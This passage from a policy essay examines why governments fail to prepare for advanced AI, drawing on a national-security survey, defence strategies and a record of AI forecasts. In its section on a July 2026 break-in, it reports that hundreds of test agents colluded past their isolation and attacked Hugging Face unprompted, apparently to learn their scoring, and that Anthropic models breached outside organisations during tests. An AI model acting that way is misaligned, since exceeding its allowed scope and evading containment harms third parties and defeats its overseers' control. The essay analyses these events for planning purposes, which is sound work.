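More than 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Only about seven respondents had not worked on AI policy, too few to show what the rest of the national security workforce thinks. IST recruited through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and sent 350 invitations. People who found the subject dull or overblown had less reason to spend up to 50 minutes responding, even for $150. The researchers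 acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue.

The money came from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group behind a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and two of the survey's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also advised on the questions. The funding may have influenced which questions IST asked, but it is no reason to think that respondents gave false answers. Every participant also saw the response options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

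IST also describes some results too strongly. The foreword states that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. Only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk and the level they would accept. Of those, 45 percent put the risk above their limit and another 16 percent put it in the same range. Together they make up 61 percent of the 56, or 34 people, which is 31 percent of the whole sample. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Mariami Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33 percent, so the typical respondent thought it would probably not happen.

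The question about control is vague as well. "Outside human control" could describe a single program that exceeds its limits for a few hours or a system that nobody can shut down. Different readings of the phrase may partly explain the wide spread of answers.

Respondents' comments about their colleagues pose a larger problem for the third explanation. The researchers report near-universal agreement in the comments that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one respondent wrote. Another wrote, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." If these comments are accurate, the specialists have accepted the warning, but the wider failure is that the people around them dismiss it. A few respondents made the opposite complaint, that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to fit into military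 equipment.

IST could distinguish between these explanations by asking the same questions of officials who do not work on AI, such as those who plan shipbuilding or write the personnel budget. If these officials also expected AGI in the early 2030s, their plans would show that they had failed to act on their own beliefs. If they had never considered the question, the specialists' forecasts would do little to explain the plans.

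### The futures that official strategies name

Published strategies give a rough idea of what those other officials plan for. The US National Security Strategy of late 2025 names AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the fields that will decide future military power, and it calls for American technology and standards to lead the world. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 has four priorities, none of them about AI: defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to carry more of the burden and rebuilding the arms industry. In March 2025 the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment warned that China wanted to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

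Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 aims for a digital network connecting sensors and weapons by 2027 and a "tech-enabled" force by 2035. The median IST respondent expects AGI in 2032, three years before that force is due. These documents treat AI mainly as a valuable tool that rivals are competing to own. They plan for large improvements in the tool, but much less for a world in which AI does most intellectual work or acts against its owners' wishes.

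Other parts of government have considered such a world. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which advanced systems are hard to control and one in which the AI industry disappoints. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whoever wrote that had considered AI acting against its makers' intentions and judged it a smaller danger than falling behind. The judgment may be badly wrong, but more imagination would not necessarily change it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave speed the same priority and directed the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and adopt the most advanced models faster.

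An omission from a published strategy is weaker evidence of a failure of imagination, because governments leave things out for many reasons. *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 update to Congress on its defence strategy listed accomplishments while masking depleted arsenals and a quiet retreat from European defence. Pentagon officials surely knew the state of their own arsenals. They may likewise have plans for advanced AI that they consider secret or embarrassing.

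### A new committee and two old offices

Congress has gone further than the strategies. It gave the secretary of defense until 1 April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, an unofficial copy of part of the annual defence authorisation act. The committee's senior officials must forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries are doing and plan for advanced systems such as AGI, according to a summary in the legal publication Lawfare. An earlier proposal, introduced by Senator Mike Rounds in July 2025, would have called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The final name dropped the term, although DefenseScoop still used it in the headline *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

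The public record contains much more about what the committee should do than about what it has done. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote in July 2026, three months after the deadline, that senior officials "will formulate" policy through it, but they may have been paraphrasing the statute. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing in September, mention the committee but no forecast or policy from it, and they leave open whether such bodies will change the Pentagon's pattern of fielding new technology slowly.

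By November 2026, the Pentagon had also renamed its main AI office on President Trump's orders, from the Chief Digital and AI Office to the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts quickly complained that the renamed office gave the public less information than its predecessor had. The new name shows that the term superintelligence is now used at the top of government, but it isn't evidence of whether anyone there has a plan for it.

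Meanwhile, two older offices whose job was to look decades ahead have been weakened. The Office of Net Assessment, which President Nixon created in 1973, studied military trends over 20 to 30 years. It had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, about 0.002% of American defence spending. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) credits it with foreseeing China's military challenge several decades early, and argues that the government would especially need such work as new threats emerged. On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled, in a memo that Breaking Defense (2025) obtained. He also asked for a plan to rebuild the office, due within 30 days.

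Hegseth restored the office that October with a smaller budget and lower standing. Yet in June 2026 the Department of Defense placed Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions" in its list of key officials. These are consistent if the office survives without the senior post that used to head it.

The other office was the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group, which published *Global Trends*, a report on the next two decades, every four years. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she was closing the group and accused it of pursuing a political agenda in its latest draft. The wider organisation kept shrinking, and in June 2026 an acting director removed about 50 career and political staff within days, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

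These cuts came too late to explain why governments were unprepared for the AI of 2025, since both offices were open throughout the decade in which modern AI took shape. Their loss matters more for the future, because fewer people are now assigned to think about dangers that no current policy covers. Andrew Marshall, who ran Net Assessment for four decades, would probably have worried instead about institutions misjudging their own capacity to adapt, which Shanahan and Reiner recall he considered the worst strategic error.

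### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It came close to the best American systems on several tests. A week later Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call.

Signs that DeepSeek was catching up had been public for two months when it released R1. It had previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, and in December it had published the model on which it built R1, with a long technical report. Researchers who followed this work could roughly anticipate R1. But American policy rested partly on restricting exports of advanced chips, which many in Washington expected to keep Chinese developers well behind.

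Officials had restricted chip exports because they feared that China would catch up. The timing surprised them because they had not taken seriously the possibility that China might do so so quickly and with restricted hardware. Their failure was closer to dismissing that possibility than to failing to imagine it.

The DeepSeek case only partly fits Betts's pattern. In his cases, an intelligence service tells a leader that an attack is coming. A technical report on a company's website can warn the government only after someone reads it, works out what it means for export policy and tells a person who can change that policy. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes the same weakness, that vague warnings do planners little good. If American analysts did send a clear secret memo about DeepSeek in December 2024 and officials ignored it, the case would fit Betts's pattern.

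Some of the shock was an overreaction to the same report that others had failed to read. Commentators compared DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million for training the earlier model with the total budgets of American companies, although DeepSeek had stated that the figure left out its research and earlier experiments. An official who concluded from the figure that anyone could now build leading AI for a few million dollars was mistaken.

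Policymakers cannot claim to be surprised again by the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI models. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the Stanford AI Index, which put the difference between the two countries' leading models at about 3 points in 2026, down from 17 in 2023.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. IST's survey was still open at the time, but Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the day after the survey closed. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

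METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. It also reported that about 700 had joined the attack. No person had told them to attack the company, and their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test would score them.

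Much of this was foreseeable in general terms. Of the 42 people who answered IST's questions on cybersecurity, 92 percent thought that existing agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a model given a faulty hacking exercise went outside the exercise's intended limits to get the answer. Jim Mitre told senators in March 2025 that AI might act beyond human control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that AI safety specialists knew in theory about every ability the agents displayed, including secret cooperation.

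That last claim benefits from hindsight, and knowing that something is possible in theory is different from expecting it in July. Before the attack, nobody had publicly warned that hundreds of agents would organise themselves during a test and break into a named American company. The practitioners were also focused on a different kind of threat. When they ranked AI's threats to national security, 72 percent put deliberate misuse by an adversary in their top three, but no adversary was behind this attack.

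A more specific warning had gone unnoticed. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). If Anthropic had recognised these incidents in April and told its competitors and the government, OpenAI would have had almost three months to check whether its own tests could reach outside systems. Like the flight-school reports of 2001, this evidence meant little until someone knew to look for it.

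The three kinds of failure therefore apply to different parts of the episode. The failure to foresee the scale of the agents' cooperation comes closest to non-conception. OpenAI's trust in the isolation of its tests was nearer to dismissal, since its earlier experience gave it a reason to doubt such barriers. The government's failure was mostly inaction. A Senate subcommittee had heard the general warning 16 months earlier, but IST's respondents still knew of no process for acting on a sign of lost control.

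Officials responded to the attack largely by requesting information. Members of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. These were sensible first steps, but they could not have stopped a second attack.

### Which failure the evidence fits best

Inaction best explains the American government's failure, at least for dangers that people have described in general terms. Congress had ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI, the Pentagon had written about misalignment, and experienced practitioners expected AGI within a few years. So it is hard to argue that the institutions as a whole had never thought of these futures, but they had not built the means to test systems independently, collect reports of near misses or decide who acts when control fails.

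Dismissal still explains a good deal. It fits R1 better than inaction does, and IST's respondents believe it is common among their colleagues. Their testimony has the same weakness as that of Collins and Danzig, because people who specialise in a danger tend to think everyone else neglects it. But the survey reached almost nobody outside the specialism, so it cannot rule dismissal out. The conclusion that the failure is one of inaction is therefore firmer for institutions than for the individuals who run them.

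Some of the inaction is also deliberate. An agency that lacks staff or legal authority needs Congress to provide them, but the Pentagon chose to move fast in its AI strategy, and changing that would take evidence that speed does more harm than its leaders think. The incidents of July 2026 are some of that evidence, though the strategy's defenders can reply that the agents did limited damage and that a Chinese lead would do more.

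A failure of imagination remains most plausible for details such as how many agents might cooperate and where they would strike. Better forecasts might provide some of those details, and a record of near misses would provide others. The signs from April were the kind that the 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to watch for, but they were in a company's test records, and the government had no routine way to learn about them.

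## What the forecasting record shows

Informed people's past forecasts of AI should mostly have been too low if a habit of expecting continuity misleads them, and too high if enthusiasm does. Good forecasts that officials ignored would suggest that the problem was inaction. Since 2021, researchers have collected enough forecasts with specific numbers and dates to compare some of them with what happened.

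The Brier score is a common measure of how accurate a probability forecast was. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance scores 0.81 if it happens, which is (0.1 − 1)², and 0.01 if it doesn't. Repeated misses in one direction are stronger evidence of bias than a single bad score, provided the misses are separate.

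### The MATH forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, on which the best system then scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by 30 June 2022, but the result was 50.3 percent, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). Their forecasts were also too low on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects (57 percent forecast, 68 percent achieved), and slightly low on a video test. On the fourth benchmark, which tests whether AI can recognise images altered to fool it, they expected more progress than there was.

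Odds make the size of the forecasting error on MATH clearer. A score of 6.9 percent means 0.074 right answers for every wrong one. The forecasters in effect expected this ratio to double within a year, to about 0.145, but it rose almost fourteenfold, to 1.01.

Some of this was bad luck. Google released the record-breaking result on the day the question closed, so a delay of one day would have made the forecasters look much better. The contest's website also limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50 percent by 2026, and Google reached it four years early. Steinhardt thought most AI researchers would have done worse. In 2021 he had been surprised that the contest's forecasters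 expected a score above 50 percent by 2025.

After being badly surprised, forecasters did better the next year, though some overcorrected. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares several groups' predictions for June 2023, when the best MATH score was 69.6 percent, just below the middle of the range he had published a year earlier. The crowd on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and score forecasts, was too optimistic, with a final median of 76.3 percent, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*.

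### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of informed opinion from before ChatGPT is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gathered 169 people. Some were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons or climate. Others were superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events but no special knowledge of these subjects. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results in AI.

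| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts gave them 24.6 percent. The outcomes were far from independent because the same improvements in language models produced all of them, so the forecasts are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' estimates would have implied about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening.

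The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were 32 to 60 times the actual amount. If they had generally expected little change, they would have erred in the other direction.

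FRI also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change on every question and one that extended the existing trend. Over the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. FRI explains that many questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The group's median did much better than a typical member, but the evidence that it beat the no-change rule is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

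Across a mixed list of dangers, the continuity assumption was as good a guide as a typical expert's judgment, which weakens the case for planners abandoning it altogether. But it failed badly on a few questions about AI, and planners could not have learned that from its average performance.

### Has the error shrunk?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 14 percent on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent before FRI had published the forecasts.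 The 2026 forecast was too low, but a reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so the experts expected about two correct answers and GPT-5.2 gave five.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The longest time horizon at 80 percent reliability was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a specialist in AI forecasting made predictions in mid-January and by early March thought her number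 for METR's measure was clearly too low.

The most striking miss may be in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The claim may still fail, because mathematicians could need several years to check it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says that nearly everyone failed to foresee this, including him. He had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

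The panel's forecast on this subject looks better than the survey's. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. A solution in 2026 is compatible with that forecast. To call it a miss, one would need to know how much of the 60 percent the experts had assigned to the first year or two.

Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, gives two reasons for his errors. AI began to improve faster in 2024, but he often averaged the old rate and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a difficult benchmark like a rise from 10 to 12 percent, when it takes about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. The MATH result fits Erdil's warning that extrapolation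 fails on tasks AI can barely do, and Todd's second reason suggests that part of the remedy is to extrapolate from proportional changes in scores rather than percentage points.

### People who already expected a great deal

Those forecasters may have guessed too low because they were sceptical about AI. A survey of predictions for 2025 by AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, helps test this explanation, because half of its 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how accurate the respondents' predictions were.

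| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: ordinary computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
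| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These enthusiasts forecast benchmark scores closely, guessing too low on two and too high on one. They had some help from OpenAI, which announced scores for its new model, o3, around the time the survey opened, including 24 percent on FrontierMath. A respondent's date for AGI was a poor guide to how well they predicted the next year. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was too small to mean much.

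The survey's revenue forecasts were far too low. Its starting figure was out of date, but even a forecaster who started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that ends with superintelligence and, in one version, human extinction, was more ambitious than any of these surveys. Its writers checked it early in 2026 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Todd cites their later estimate of 70 to 90 percent. In the scenario, an AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70 percent of the scenario's pace, that milestone would arrive around January 2028, and at 90 percent, in mid-2027. The scenario underestimated the largest AI company's revenue, putting it at $38 billion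 a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The people grading *AI 2027* also wrote it, and they can grade only the early, measurable part. Accurately predicting benchmark scores and revenue for 2026 gives little support to the later chapters, in which AIs design their successors and deceive their makers. The grading does weaken the objection that the story was absurd from the start. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* moved the same group's forecast dates slightly earlier.

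Company leaders were too optimistic more often than anyone else. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised in six months arrived in six to 18. According to State of AI Report's *Predictions*, an annual review by investors, most of its own failed predictions were wrong about timing rather than direction. Its 2023 prediction that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model was marked wrong a year later, but came true after that. An error of a year or two in an otherwise correct forecast may not matter for a budget, but it can matter a lot for an irreversible decision.

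### Viruses and computer intrusions

Security planners care more about what AI could help an attacker do than about its ability in mathematics. In a Forecasting Research Institute study from around the start of 2025, most of the 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted that AI would match a team of leading virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work only after 2030. The biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and found that it already matched such a team.

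The same experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. An official who recorded 0.3 percent and planned to review it in 2030 would, within months, have been using a figure that was five times too low by the experts' own reasoning. This is the clearest case in the record of a forecasting error that could have changed a security decision.

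But a written test differs from laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they attempted tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better at most of the individual steps, including growing cells (69 percent against 55), but chance could explain those differences.

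So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit, and it did not test the stronger models of 2026. It does show why someone could underestimate AI's score on a virology test and still be right to doubt that novices would soon make viruses. On a related question, AI Digest's respondents gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Epoch AI treats this as an underestimate, but an event with a 30 percent chance should happen nearly one time in three, and the rating reflects a company's judgment of its product rather than any harm.

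Forecasts of AI's hacking ability have also been too low. In AI Digest's survey, the largest benchmark error was on Cybench, partly because some respondents expected companies to withhold alarming scores. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By the time the institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026, the newest systems were ahead of its trend. A shorter doubling time makes a large difference within two years, because a quantity grows eightfold if it doubles every eight months and 64-fold if it doubles every four.

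### Where forecasters expected too much

The best-documented overestimate comes from an early 2025 study by METR, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, while economists predicted a 39 percent cut and machine-learning experts 38 percent. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by about 20 percent.

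METR's programmers were unusual in knowing their own code so well that a newcomer's suggestions, human or machine, could easily slow them down. In February 2026 METR reported that returning programmers from the original group now finished about 18 percent faster with AI, although the margin of error included no benefit. Newly recruited programmers gained about 4 percent. METR thought both figures were probably too low, because many participants had begun to hold back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The forecasts of early 2025 may therefore have been right about the direction but a year or more early.

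Older predictions about whole occupations were much further off. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or possibly ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology. AI had become good at finding particular diseases in scans, but radiologists also choose tests, advise other doctors and answer for mistakes. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in one Texas city in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Another company, Waymo, had been carrying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix since 2020, so the technology worked long before it was common.

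These examples suggest that people underestimate AI's scores and overestimate its effects, and several results fit this pattern. AI Digest's respondents were roughly right about benchmarks but expected over three times as much public concern as there was. METR's experts knew that AI did well on programming tests and wrongly inferred that it would save expert programmers time.

Revenue and adoption don't fit the rule, although both are real-world effects. AI Digest's enthusiasts forecast barely half the revenue AI companies reached in 2025. Superforecasters on FRI's panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Most panellists thought AI would assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent. Most also correctly expected no large effect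 on national output or employment by now.

The errors divide more clearly by how many other people have to change what they do. Forecasters underestimated how quickly people would adopt tools they could buy for themselves, such as chatbots. Replacing radiologists requires hospitals, insurers, regulators and courts to accept a new arrangement, and enthusiasts predicted it years too early. This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations absorb technology slowly but attackers need not wait for them. As the biology trial illustrates, though, a person acting alone still has to master the physical work.

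This comparison is flawed because panels of forecasters with no product to sell made most of the low forecasts, while many of the high ones came from founders and famous scientists speaking in public, and people remember those because they failed visibly. Testing the rule would require asking the same people about scores and effects at the same time, as AI Digest did, but the forecasts it collected contain too few clear errors to establish a rule. On the seven measures above, the clearest errors were three underestimates (Cybench, OSWorld and revenue) and two overestimates, one of a benchmark and one of an effect.

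### Dates for AGI

Nobody can yet score the forecasts that planners ask about most. In spring 2026, FRI asked a panel about AGI, defined as a system that could outperform the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of it happening before 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

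The experts' often quoted date of 2050 assumes that AGI will arrive this century. The median views were an 80 percent chance that it will and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that it arrives by 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5) and would not reach 50 percent until some years later.

Other groups give very different forecasts, partly because they answer different questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that the survey of AI researchers that produced a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task also produced a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is hard to defend, because once machines could do every task better and more cheaply, any jobs people still did would remain mostly by choice. Rewording a single question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The national security practitioners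 in IST's survey expected AGI in 2032, and some leaders of AI companies expect it within four years.

Most forecast dates for advanced AI have moved earlier. In the survey of researchers, the date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116 in one year. Erdil recounts that in 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come in 20 years and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the earlier estimates were poor, because a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year ought to move it now. The latest estimate could still be too early.

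By contrast, forecasters on Metaculus's well-known question about "weakly general AI" moved their median date later between 2025 and 2026. In July 2026 the median was August 2028. To count, a single system must pass a version of the Turing test, do well on two academic tests and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, from limited play. AI companies have little reason to build or submit a system that does all four. Forecasters may have moved the date because they became less impressed by AI, or because they noticed that nobody was trying to meet the conditions.

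Planners also cannot use accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose date to trust. In the 2022 tournament, FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views about catastrophe by 2100. Participants who feared AI had predicted the near future about as well as those who didn't.

### Why the score is not settled

Evidence from benchmarks is skewed towards the conclusion that people underestimate AI. Researchers design new benchmarks around tasks that existing systems do badly, so scores start low and have much more room to rise than to fall. Sarma and colleagues note that AI often reaches the top of leading benchmarks within two years. A list of forecasts about new benchmarks will therefore include many that could easily prove too low. Writers also choose which forecasts to recall. Todd's scorecard appeared in October 2026, after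 a month of startling results in mathematics. A critic who instead listed robots and driverless cars that arrived later than predicted could conclude that people overestimate AI.

The questions answered so far are the short-term ones. FRI could score only 38 of the 172 questions from its tournament, and the next group will have answers in 2030. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Most questions about slow changes in armies, alliances and economies are still open, and the case for continuity is strongest on those questions.

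As with GPT-4's bar exam result, a high score can mean less than it seems to. RE-Bench contains seven tidy research problems with quick feedback, while an AI company's engineers work with millions of lines of code and many unfinished projects at once. Some systems' training data included the test questions. A planner can learn something about the pace of AI research from forecasters' underestimates of such scores, but still has to work out what an adversary could do with the systems.

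Few of the people in these studies plan defence budgets or write intelligence estimates. The tournament's participants were subject experts and practised forecasters, and AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. If people who follow AI closely guessed too low on MATH, officials who don't might have guessed even lower, but nobody surveyed them. A ministry could start its own record cheaply by having its analysts answer FRI's questions and comparing their answers with those of FRI's participants a year later.

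The wording of questions can also mislead. FRI's panel had to choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …*, objected that respondents could not answer "none of these". Like the people who saw a pruned fault tree, they had to fit every possible future into the categories they were given. FRI had also asked people to predict how the panel would eventually divide among the three options. Someone certain that progress would land on the border between moderate and rapid might predict an even split without believing that either scenario had a 50 percent chance. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI revised its report after critics explained this.

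AI may soon provide many more forecasts. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future*). By July 2026 several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, because FRI last collected human forecasts for the test in 2024 and has to estimate how people would do now. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but FRI acknowledges the same weakness. That September an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a live contest against hundreds of entrants (Hindustan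 Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*), so Cowen's estimate looks much closer than Silver's.

Cheap forecasts would help planners most if they predicted the effects of different choices. For example, an official needs to know how requiring companies to report near misses would change the chance of an accident, which a forecast of accidents alone does not show. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when FRI tested them in about late 2025, and specialists believed in late 2026 that the systems still trailed the best human forecasters.

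Even a perfect forecaster can only answer questions that somebody has asked. In June 2026, an official might have wanted to know the probability that, within two months, AI agents would leave a safety test and break into an outside company. Any answer above a few percent would have justified checking how companies isolate their tests. Anthropic's models had already done something similar that spring without Anthropic noticing. But the official would first have had to think of the event and describe it well enough for someone to estimate its probability.

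## Writing scenarios and what they do to judgment

Many officials write scenarios to find events that nobody has thought to ask forecasters about. They pick out forces that could change the world and combine them into several different stories. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of the techniques, describes sets of scenarios that range from the expected future to the "wildcard", because a planner who prepares only for the expected future may face a different one.

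Military analysts developed scenario writing in the 1950s, and businesses took it up. By 1981, 38 percent of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it, according to Phadnis et al. (2017). It became famous because planners at Royal Dutch Shell had described a sharp rise in oil prices before one happened in 1973. But people retell that case because it turned out well, so it is poor evidence of how often scenarios help.

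### Building a set of scenarios

Most scenario writers follow roughly the same steps. Suppose a defence ministry has to protect the national electricity grid from AI-assisted attacks until 2031.

1. Choose the decision. "How should we prepare for AI?" is too broad to test a plan against. The ministry asks whether to spend its money on watching the few companies and countries that build the strongest AI, or on repairing the grid's software and training engineers to run it by hand.
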